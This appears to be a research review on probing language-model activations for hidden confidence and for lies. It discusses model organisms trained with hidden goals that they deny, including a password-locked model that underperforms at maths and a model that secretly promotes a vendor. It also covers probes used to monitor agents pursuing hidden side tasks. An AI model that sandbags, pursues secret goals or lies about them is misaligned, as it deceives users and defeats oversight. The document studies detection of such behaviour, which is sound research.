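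The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested a probe that predicts when shortcuts in physics problems will mislead a model. The probe beat a word-frequency classifier by 0.11 AUROC and a classifier based on the model's written reasoning by 0.16. It beat a baseline fitted to the entropy of the model's output by only 0.033, and the 95% interval (−0.074 to 0.141) includes zero. If the paper had used only the first two baselines, its results would have looked like clear evidence that the probe finds information missing from the output.

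*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.814 for a probe on a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.778 for a classifier using text features. Adding the probe's score to the text classifier raised its AUROC by 0.037 (interval 0.034 to 0.040), a small but reliable gain. The gain over output probabilities might be even smaller, since the text classifier didn't use them.

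A baseline that uses only two token scores can also make information seem hidden in the activations when it is available elsewhere in the output. *What do your logits know?*, a paper from Apple, tests models that process images by asking whether a particular object is present. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the activations identified the object's colour with 85% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 12%. A classifier given only the scores for "yes" and "no" reached 14%, but one given the 30 to 40 highest token scores reached 84%.

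Anyone who can read a model's activations can also calculate its token scores, so every probe study can make this comparison. People who use a model through a commercial interface often can't. The Apple researchers note that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models expose the 20 highest scores, but access varies between models and interfaces. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" but still received some from GPT-5.1. Logprobs are the logarithms of the token probabilities. Another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, dates the restriction on reasoning models to o1-preview. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, on Google's forum, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting logprobs from Gemini through an OpenAI-compatible interface, and a reply confirmed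 that the interface didn't support them.

Users who can't see token scores can estimate them by asking the same question many times, if the interface samples answers at random. This works poorly when the useful differences lie among high probabilities. The best threshold for Qwen3-0.6B was a probability of about 95% for "YES", and estimating a 95% probability with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 answers to each question.

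## Do models represent better confidence than they state?

Many users can't see a model's token scores, so they have only the confidence it states in words, which is often too high. Probes trained to predict correctness usually give more accurate estimates. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, take this as evidence that models encode how likely they are to be right but fail to express it. However, a probe can also be more accurate than the stated confidence just because it learned from labelled answers or recognizes hard questions.

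### Asking a model how sure it is

The simplest method is to ask for a number. Miao and Ungar showed models a question and asked them to rate their chance of solving it from 0 to 100, without actually solving it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, showed each model its own earlier answer and had it choose one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

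In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the model EF-8B wrote a forecast and then a probability p that the forecast was correct. Its prompt included the scoring rule, which gave −(1 − p)² for a correct forecast and −1 − p² for a wrong one. The expected score is highest when p equals the true chance of being right, so overstating p lowers it. EF-8B still stated about 50% on average across a wide range of sampling settings, but was right about 37% of the time.

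Stated confidence also depends on when researchers ask for it. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after they answered. On mathematics, the average AUROC for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.61 before they answered to 0.77 afterwards. Five open models improved only from 0.59 to 0.62.

Small additions to the prompt can shift stated confidence much further. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B, Miao and Ungar got ratings of roughly 95% to 100% from the plain question. When they also told the model to assume it was probably wrong, the ratings fell to roughly 10% to 20%.

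Models often express confidence in phrases such as "I think", which have no fixed numerical meaning. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether each model at least uses such phrases consistently. They estimated the model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many did not contradict it. For each phrase, they then averaged the estimates for the sentences that contained it.

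For GPT-5, these averages were off by 0.11 on new answers from the same dataset and by 0.26 on a different dataset, so no single number for "I think" will suit every dataset. For most models, the phrases kept a similar order across datasets, but much of this similarity came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation across datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B.

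### Predicting correctness and reading confidence

Most confidence probes learn from answers labelled right or wrong, but Miao and Ungar trained theirs on the share of correct answers in 50 attempts. Both kinds of probe learn to predict correctness, which may not match the model's own confidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 49 of 50 attempts and Canberra once. Its accuracy is 2%, so a good accuracy probe should read close to 2%. But the model gives the same answer almost every time and might state 98% confidence. The low reading would be useful to someone checking the answer, but it wouldn't show that the model represents low confidence in it, because the probe might have learned from its training examples that the model often gets this kind of question wrong.

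Accuracy labels also give the same score, zero, to a model that repeats one wrong answer 50 times and to a model that gives 50 different wrong answers, although only the second looks unsure.

To read the model's own confidence, researchers need a label based on something the model does. The studies in this area use several labels:

| Training label | What the probe predicts | Used by |
|---|---|---|
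| Whether an answer was right | Correctness | *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*; Kale |
| Share of 50 attempts that were right | Accuracy on the question | Miao and Ungar |
| The confidence the model stated | What the model will state | Miao and Ungar; Kumaran and colleagues |
| The model's recalibrated output probability | How strongly the model favours its answer | Kumaran and colleagues |
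| Whether ten sampled answers disagreed | Consistency | Ghosh and colleagues |

Even a probe trained on a behavioural label may rely on the question alone. Ghosh and colleagues found that, on factual questions, their consistency probe usually became informative within the first 5% of the model's depth. But in nine of the eleven combinations of model and factual dataset, the probe at the first informative layer did no better than a classifier that used only word frequencies in the prompt. The early signal may therefore reflect which questions tend to produce varied answers, before the model has retrieved anything.

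### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar trained their accuracy probe on activations at the end of a prompt that asked for an answer and didn't mention confidence. At layer 21 of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's readings correlated with accuracy at 0.80. On held-out questions, the best accuracy probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy between questions. A second probe, trained on activations from the rating prompt, explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

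They then compared the weights of the two probes, **u** and **v**, by calculating the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

A cosine of 1 means that the probes' weights point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so the probes' weights were almost as unrelated as random ones. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it will state.

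Two probes with orthogonal weights can still give correlated readings. Suppose three questions produce the activations (0.9, 0.8), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.2), and one probe reads the first number while the other reads the second. Their weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal, but their readings are perfectly correlated. The covariance of two readings is **u**ᵀΣ**v**, where **u** and **v** are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. A cosine of zero between the weights implies a covariance of zero between the readings only under special conditions, such as when the components of the activations all have the same variance and are uncorrelated with each other.

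The comparison was also flawed because the two probes were trained on different prompts. Miao and Ungar addressed both issues in an appendix, using the same activations to find ten directions for accuracy and ten for confidence. The average angle between the two sets was 76° to 80°, about the same as for random sets. The most closely related readings from the two sets had a correlation of 0.23 to 0.36 at most layers, with a maximum of 0.40. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with at least 96% of its explanatory power, while removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%.

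These tests make a hidden overlap less likely, but they used a weaker accuracy signal. The accuracy directions uniquely explained 17% to 28% of the variation in accuracy, compared with up to 55% for the main probe. The result also depends on how the researchers define a direction. When they subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings, and did the same for accuracy, the cosine between the two directions reached 0.26, rather than below 0.04.

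When Miao and Ungar prompted the model for both a rating and a solution, the cosine of these average-based directions fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for competence. But their prompt puts the rating first, and they report using activations from the end of the prompt throughout. The model hadn't written any reasoning yet, so the reversal must come from how it processed the instructions and the question.

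Orthogonality is also weak evidence of unexpressed knowledge. A probe trained on stated confidence finds whatever predicts the stated number. Tests of the models' answers had already shown that this number barely tracks accuracy, so the probe's weights should differ from those of a probe trained on accuracy. The orthogonality therefore reflects the miscalibration but doesn't explain it. Miao and Ungar did show that pushing activations along the stated-confidence direction changes the rating, and they used this to bring ratings closer to the accuracy probe's estimates. That doesn't show that the model itself uses the accuracy direction.

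### Better scale or better ranking?

A probe can improve on stated confidence by correcting its scale, by ranking right answers above wrong ones more often, or both. The forecasting study, by researchers at Goodfire and Eternis, is a clear example of a correction in scale. The researchers trained probes on one forecast per question, at each of EF-8B's 36 layers and at seven points in its written reasoning, and chose a covariance probe at layer 21, read near the end. They tested it on 3,020 forecasts for 302 questions. In two further experiments, they applied the same method to Zhipu's GLM models:

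| Model | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC | Probe ECE | Stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF-8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The probe halved EF-8B's calibration error but was no better at distinguishing right forecasts from wrong ones. EF-8B's stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5, but those above 0.5 were too high. Forecasts at 0.75, for example, were right only 44% of the time.

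Recalibrating the stated probabilities could correct this without a probe. One common method, isotonic regression, replaces each stated probability with the success rate of past answers with similar stated probabilities, and never gives a higher one a lower replacement. It would turn 0.75 into about 0.44. The forecasts would keep their order, apart from possible ties, so the AUROC would remain about 0.758. With enough past forecasts, the calibration error should fall to roughly the probe's level or lower, though the study didn't test this for its forecasts.

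Calibration also depended on the probe's design. Attention probes separated right and wrong forecasts about as well as covariance probes, but were persistently overconfident. This difference would be surprising if the activations held a calibrated confidence that a probe only had to read. The researchers also seem to have chosen the covariance probe using test-set results, which may have made its error look slightly too low.

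A correction learned on one kind of question may not carry over to another. On sports questions from a different source, the probe's calibration error was 0.064, compared with 0.089 for the stated probabilities. On questions from Al Jazeera, the probe's error was 0.140, compared with 0.178. The probe's error was lower on both sets, but on the Al Jazeera questions it was three times as high as on the original test. Simple recalibration might have transferred better or worse than the probe.

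The GLM models offer better evidence that activations carry information missing from stated confidence, because the probes also improved the ranking. Some of this improvement could have come from the text, since the probes read activations from the written reasoning, which often contained a draft answer or a probability. With those cases removed, GLM-4.5-Air's probe still led by 0.110 AUROC (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149). GLM-4.7-Flash's probe led by 0.055, but the interval just includes zero (−0.006 to 0.111).

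A mathematics experiment in the same paper did compare a probe with recalibrated stated confidence. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to state calibrated confidence, trained a probe on one set of problems, and tested both on 580 attempts at harder competition problems. Recalibrated stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 versus 0.143), and could also have a lower error on more familiar problems. But the probe was better at identifying wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the best alternative, a measure based on the probabilities of the response's tokens.

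Kale found that on factual and logical questions, the best probes reduced calibration error by 0.17 to 0.20 and raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15, compared with stated confidence. The gains in mathematics were smaller, with AUROC rising by 0.05 to 0.07.

The calibration figures need some caution, because Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the total. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and always states 80%. If a researcher discards right answers until only 65% of the remaining answers are right, the model will look overconfident by 15 points. A probe trained on the same selection will have learned the 65% rate. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of right answers, so the selection is unlikely to explain the improvements in ranking. Part of those improvements could come from labelled training examples, which only the probe had.

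### What drives a decision not to answer

If models use an internal estimate of their chance of being right, it should affect what they do. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. They first had the models choose an answer, then asked the same questions again with abstaining as a fifth option.

They measured each model's initial confidence in two ways. One was the label the model stated, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The other, which they call calibrated confidence, was the output probability of the chosen answer after dividing all the logits by a constant, which was 4.1 for GPT-4o. With only two options, a lead of 4.1 logits would normally give a probability of 98%, and the division reduces it to 73%.

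GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, even though every question had a correct option. A 10-percentage-point increase in calibrated confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points. This confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily a search could find relevant information.

Stated confidence was a poor guide to whether answers were right, and a worse one than calibrated confidence, but it still improved predictions of when each of the four models would abstain. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

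Kumaran and colleagues then trained probes on Gemma 3 27B's activations at the last token before its answer. The probes explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in calibrated confidence. The activations explained another 27% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what calibrated confidence could explain, and another 45% of the variation in calibrated confidence beyond what stated confidence could explain. The researchers conclude that each measure captures only part of a richer representation of confidence in the model.

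Kumaran and colleagues found little sign of hidden knowledge about correctness. A probe for correctness had an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for calibrated confidence. After removing what the two confidence measures could explain, the remaining correctness signal predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, almost chance. They conclude that confidence signals drive abstention, rather than privileged access to whether an answer is correct.

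That conclusion may not extend to tasks where activations predict correctness much better. Gemma had little information about correctness to use (AUROC 0.59), whereas the probe in the mathematics experiment reached 0.929. The mathematics probe also had the advantage of reading the activations after the model had worked through the problem.

The researchers also shifted Gemma's activations along a direction meant to represent confidence, to test whether confidence causes abstention. Shifting them towards low confidence raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, and shifting them towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. But the researchers had built the direction by comparing cases where the model favoured its best answer over abstaining by a wide margin with cases where the margin was narrow, so the direction already reflected how likely the model was to abstain. Shifting activations along it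 would probably change the abstention rate whether or not it represents confidence in the answer.

### Measures that move apart during a conversation

If stated confidence, output probabilities and a correctness probe all measured the same underlying confidence, they would usually rise and fall together. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested this by having a user reply to a model's first answer before the model answered again. Tran trained a probe to predict whether first answers were correct, then applied it unchanged after the second answer. The other measures were stated confidence, the average probability of the answer's tokens, and P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true.

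The table gives the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions:

| User's reply | Stated confidence | Answer probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Rejects the answer and proposes a wrong one | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Rejects the answer and gives the right one | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user gave the right answer, accuracy rose from about 60% to 84.5%, but stated confidence fell. When the user only asked again, accuracy hardly changed, but the probe's readings and the answer probabilities rose.

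For first answers, the probe added little to what the output already showed. Its AUROC on questions it hadn't seen was 0.848, compared with 0.852 for both the answer probability and P(True). Stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.564, so comparing the probe with stated confidence alone would have been misleading. After the user proposed a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.649, while P(True) stayed at 0.862.

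Tran explains the probe's decline using 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong after the user asked again. The probe's readings rose by an average of 0.32 on these errors, even when Tran tested it only on questions it hadn't been trained on. The readings also rose when the model switched to the right answer, and fell when the user talked the model out of a right answer. Tran therefore argues that, in this model, the probe tracks the answer the model keeps, not whether that answer is true.

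The finding is exploratory. Tran registered two other hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. On unseen questions, Llama 3 8B showed a smaller rise, but the result didn't hold for Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral or Phi-4. Because the training data contained only first answers, the probe might also respond to an answer being repeated in the conversation. Probes trained on shuffled labels didn't produce the same rise in Qwen2.5-7B, so the rise is probably not an effect that repetition has on every probe.

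### Agreement that depends on the method

Stated confidence varies with the format of the question, and it can also be very coarse. Ghosh and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter base model used essentially two of the five available labels, "certain" and "no idea". The gap between represented and stated confidence for a given answer then depends heavily on which of two extreme numbers the researchers subtract.

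Pooling results can make the measures seem to agree. Across all their test questions, Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.086 between stated confidence and their consistency probe. The correlation rose to 0.83 after they recalibrated both measures separately for each combination of model and dataset. They attribute most of this rise to differences in difficulty. If both measures average 80% on an easy dataset and 20% on a hard one, they will be strongly correlated overall, even if they rank the answers within each dataset differently.

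Fixed cutoffs can also distort the results. Ghosh and colleagues counted cases in which recalibrated stated confidence and agreement among sampled answers fell on opposite sides of 50%. Stated confidence was the lower of the two in 90 cases and the higher in 9. This imbalance is weak evidence that the models greatly understated their confidence, because recalibrated stated confidence was rarely above 50% and the average difference between the two measures was only −0.006.

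### Disagreement about the internal signal

Miao and Ungar describe the internal signal as an estimate of accuracy that the model does not use when it states its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the activations contain several kinds of confidence, which affect behaviour even when they predict correctness poorly. Tran's results suggest that a probe trained on correctness may partly detect how firmly the model holds an answer.

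Even the studies that emphasize commitment differ on which measure reflects it. Tran cites a later single-author paper by Kumaran, in which stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would commit to its answer than whether the answer was correct, while calibrated token probabilities tracked correctness. In Tran's experiment, the correctness probe followed the answer that Qwen2.5-7B kept, while the model's stated confidence fell whatever the user said.

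Some of the disagreement comes from differences in method. The studies used different labels and read the activations at different times, and several of the main results each come from a single model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A probe that predicts accuracy before the model answers could be detecting a difficult question, while one that reads the activations after a long solution could be detecting a mistake in the working.

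Errors that a model repeats consistently would help separate these accounts, because a signal for accuracy should be low on them and a signal for commitment should be high. The closest evidence comes from 67 of Tran's persistent errors, in which Qwen2.5-7B repeated exactly the same wrong answer. The probe's readings rose by an average of 0.40, which fits commitment better than accuracy, but the probe used for this subset had already been trained on the same questions.

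## Can a probe tell a lie from an honest mistake?

A lie and an honest mistake can consist of exactly the same words. They differ in whether the model represents its statement as false. Suppose that someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra:

| What the model represents | What it says | Is the statement true? | Is it a knowing falsehood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Sydney | No | Yes |
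| Sydney | Sydney | No | No |
| Sydney | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | No |

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, train their probes to detect when a model says something it represents as false, even if it happens to be right. Their definition doesn't cover statements that are misleading but true.

Every label in a lie-detection dataset depends on what the model represents, which is much harder to find out than a fact like the capital of Australia.

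### Establishing what a model believes

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any one of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool's output.
- The model says it when it has no reason to say otherwise. Researchers take a prompt that puts pressure on the model, remove the pressure while changing as little else as possible, and check that the model now makes the statement with high probability.
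- The model could not have done well in training without learning it. A developer who has trained a model to pursue a secret goal can use this kind of evidence.

They call a falsehood contextual if evidence in the conversation establishes the belief, and introspective if establishing it takes one of the other two kinds of evidence. The transcript is enough to label a contextual falsehood, but labelling an introspective one requires knowing about the particular model, because "I have no hidden goal" may be true of one model and false of another.

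Removing the pressure doesn't always give a clear answer. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, trained Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. To test whether the model had detected its errors, they had it write the user's next message. In these messages, the user objected to 77% of the wrong solutions, but also to 40% of the correct ones.

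Training a model to say something false doesn't guarantee that it is lying, either. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model fine-tuned to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One model, trained to believe secretly that its user was a woman, treated the user as a man in 23% of the situations where gender mattered.

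Cooney and colleagues also describe a circularity. To show that a model holds a belief it denies, researchers have to detect the belief somehow, which is already a form of lie detection. Test sets can therefore include only lies that some method can detect.

Researchers also disagree about when the model has to hold the belief. Wang and colleagues count a false statement as a lie if the model generally knows better, even if it is confused and doesn't represent the statement as false while writing it. Their definition therefore includes momentary slips that most people would call honest mistakes. A probe that reads the activations during such a slip may detect nothing, because the activations contain no sign that the statement is false. Cooney and colleagues instead require the model to know that it is lying at the time.

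### Early truth probes and the objections to them

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) wrote and collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six subjects, such as animals, cities and chemical elements. They trained small networks to tell true sentences from false ones using the activations of Meta's OPT-6.7B on five subjects, and the networks were fairly accurate on the sixth.

Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trains a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimize

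(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The method was over 80% accurate for many models and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. The exception, at 62.1%, was GPT-J, the only model in the study with the design that nearly all current language models use.

Herrmann and Levinstein tested both approaches on a larger model, LLaMA 30B. Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated sentences. Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data barely improved their accuracy on negated scientific facts, even though they had already seen the positive versions of those facts. Contrast-consistent search did no better than chance, with accuracy between 50% and 57%. At some layers, its probes had learned which sentence in each pair contained a negation, which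 satisfies the formula perfectly.

Their conceptual objections are harder to fix with more data. One is that truth overlaps with properties such as wide acceptance in any sentences researchers can label, as mentioned earlier. Consistency doesn't rule out those properties either. Suppose a probe detects whether a claim is "true and widely believed". It gives p⁺ = 0 for a true but obscure claim and p⁻ = 1 for the opposite statement. Both readings are wrong, but they add up to 1 and the loss is zero.

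They also warn against treating a probe's probabilities as the model's degrees of belief. Contrast-consistent search pushes its probe's readings towards 0 or 1, even if the model considers a statement 60% likely. Readings of 0.6 for the statement and 0.4 for its negation have a loss of 0.16, while readings of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. Such a probe can indicate whether the model leans towards true or false, but subtracting the model's stated confidence from its reading would be meaningless.

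Later researchers trained probes on deception instead of truth. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used pairs of prompts that told a model to be honest or deceptive, and reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

### The FIBS dataset

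Hollinsworth and colleagues instead trained on a very large number of contextual falsehoods and then tested on introspective ones. Their 163,016 transcripts belong to 28 families, each with its own format or subject. Nineteen of the families, with 76% of the transcripts, take conversations from existing datasets and add a question about the previous answer, followed by a reply that is either true or false.

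Another five families, with 18% of the transcripts, contain lies that models wrote themselves. Models rarely lie unprompted, so the researchers had them play games of deception, told or pressured them to lie, or placed them in long conversations in which the assistant had already behaved badly. The last four families cover special cases, such as an assistant that misreports what a tool returned. Half of all transcripts contain a knowing falsehood, and no family has more than 8,000.

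Few of the transcripts resemble what models now do in practice. Only 5.5% contain written reasoning, and nearly all come from models other than the one the probe reads. The paper describes most of the settings as simple or unrealistic. If a probe trained on this material recognizes a lie about a hidden goal, it probably didn't learn to do so from similar examples.

At test time, the researchers usually add "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtract the probe's score for the reply "No." from its score for "Yes." As a baseline that needs no probe, they use the model's own probabilities for the two replies:

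self-report = log p("No") − log p("Yes")

This is an output margin, so it can differ between a lie and a true statement even if the model replies "Yes" after both.

The FIBS probes also did well at monitoring AI agents that pursued a hidden side task. Their AUROCs were 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language-model monitors that read only the agents' visible actions.

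### One denial, two models

The main introspective test uses eight model organisms, all based on Qwen3.6-27B. Each has a hidden goal and denies it when asked. Seven come from Cooney and colleagues. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth to recommend Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out graphics processors (GPUs), but only when a line in the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer. The model recommended Bird Labs for 158 of 159 GPU questions from enterprise users and for none of 159 from free-tier users.

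The researchers compared two model organisms that denied having the same hidden goal. Only one of them had the goal, so only its denial was a lie. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning so that a reader couldn't tell the lies from the true denials using the transcripts. A probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995, and flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the true denials. This answers part of Herrmann and Levinstein's objection, because a probe that detected what most people accept, or what textbooks contain, should score identical denials the same.

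However, the two organisms were trained differently, so their activations may differ for reasons unrelated to lying. A second comparison avoids this problem by comparing one organism's lies about its own goal with its true denials of goals it doesn't have. For the Bird Labs organism, the AUROC was 0.997. The questions differ in this comparison, so their subject could have helped the probe. Neither weakness affects both comparisons, so it is reassuring that the result holds up in both.

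Results for the other organisms were less impressive, especially at a low rate of false alarms:

| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies the probe caught at 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
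| Promotes itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Gets maths questions wrong in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The self-report did as well as the probe overall, with a median AUROC of 0.913 to the probe's 0.908, and it did much better for the two organisms with a secret about gender. For most of these lies, the information the probe found in the activations had also reached the model's output probabilities. Someone with access to those probabilities could have detected them without a probe, but a monitor that read only the text could not.

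The Bird Labs organism also shows how narrow the belief can be. When the system prompt said the user was on the free tier, the organism gave the same denials, but the probe flagged only 2% of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier "persona" doesn't believe it has a hidden goal. If so, the probe was right, but an auditor who tested only the free tier would have learned nothing about the goal. The free-tier denials still tended to score higher than denials of other goals, with an AUROC of 0.75 where chance is 0.5, so the score seems to depend on something besides whether the denial is a lie.

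For the maths organism, which the probe nearly always missed, the researchers argue that the model may not believe it has the goal when asked about it without prior context. Its reasoning tends to describe it as "trained to underperform", whereas other organisms' reasoning describes what they do or know. When the researchers first had the organism answer a maths question, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. But the transcript then contained a wrong answer, so the denial that followed was closer to a contextual falsehood, the kind they had trained the probe on. Cooney and colleagues, however, had found the strongest evidence of belief in the maths organisms, which reasoned about deliberate underperformance on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions. Researchers need independent evidence that a model lacks a belief before they use that to explain a probe's failure.

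### Hints and censored topics

In a second test, Hollinsworth and colleagues established what a model believed by asking it multiple-choice questions without any pressure and keeping those it answered the same way all ten times. They then added a hint, such as "The answer key marks D as the correct answer", and collected responses that followed the hint without mentioning it. After each response they asked, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?"

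One question was about differences between two periods of prehistory. Without a hint, Qwen3.5-397B chose C every time. With a hint at D, it argued for D. The probe's contrast score for "Yes" was −0.48 after this answer, and −14.81 after the model answered C with a hint at C. The lie scored higher than every honest answer from this model, so the probe ranked it correctly. But both scores are negative, so a user who took zero as the threshold would have missed the lie.

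On models from Qwen3.5-9B upwards, the probe and the self-report both had near-perfect AUROC. At a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, the probe caught between 53% and 97% of the lies on larger models and raised false alarms on at most 7% of honest answers. On the two models with the fewest active parameters, it raised false alarms on 20% to 97% of honest answers. A well-informed reader could also do well on this test, because many of the lies were wrong answers to exam questions.

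The third test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each answer for falsehood from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only answers that scored above 90 or below 10. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on models with 9 billion parameters or more. The self-report was less consistent, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models.

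The selection makes the task easier than it sounds, because 81% to 92% of each model's answers fell between the cutoffs and were excluded. For some models, the truthful answers came from as few as 2 of the 90 questions, so the probe may have partly learned which questions invite false answers. Claude's scores show that an answer was false, but not that the model knew it was false. The best evidence that the models knew is that they sometimes told the truth about the same subjects.

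### Why Cooney and colleagues found less

Hollinsworth and colleagues write that the earlier study by Cooney and colleagues found probes "ineffective" on hidden goals. That is a little too strong.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 organisms and kept only the lies where the organism's written reasoning mentioned the secret. They also checked whether the secret affected unrelated tasks. For example, they took an organism that believed its user was a woman and asked it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the speaker's gender changes the spelling of the verb. The gender organisms based on Qwen 3.6 behaved as if they held the belief in 78% of such cases.

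They then compared detection of these trained lies with detection of lies the model was prompted to tell. The table gives median results for a probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, a new "Did-You-Lie" probe that reads the model's reply to that question, and a classifier that uses the model's yes–no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
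|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe was almost useless on trained lies when measured by balanced accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.75, no lower than the other probe's, which suggests that it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often but that its threshold, set on ordinary conversations, was misplaced. A language model that read the organisms' reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues say this result is partly an artefact, because they had selected lies that the reasoning revealed.

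On the seven organisms that both studies used, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Based on a comparison with their best single-layer linear probe, they attribute about half of the difference to the probe's design. Differences in training data, questions and base models may account for the rest. In this comparison, their probe could also read activations from the written reasoning, which mentioned the goal before every lie. With the reasoning removed and a follow-up question added, the median for the same organisms was 0.90.

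Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker hope is that a detector adds something useful to an audit that also uses other tools. An AUROC of 0.75 or 0.90 may be enough for that. The stronger hope is that a detector can support claims such as "this model does not believe it has this goal" with at least 95% confidence. A probe that catches 40% of lies at a 2% false-alarm rate, the median in the FIBS study, can't support such a claim because it misses most lies.

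### Asking the model to check itself

Wang and colleagues' comparison at Anthropic gives further reason to take self-reports seriously. They tested methods on five kinds of lie by Claude models:

- wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seemed to intend harm
- poor mathematics from the model with the password
- denials of a secret instruction, which the model had received in a simple cipher and obeyed
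- denials of a hidden goal
- false statements that a role in the prompt encouraged

They didn't let any method learn from labelled examples of these lies, because they reasoned that nobody will be able to supply the labels in the cases that matter most.

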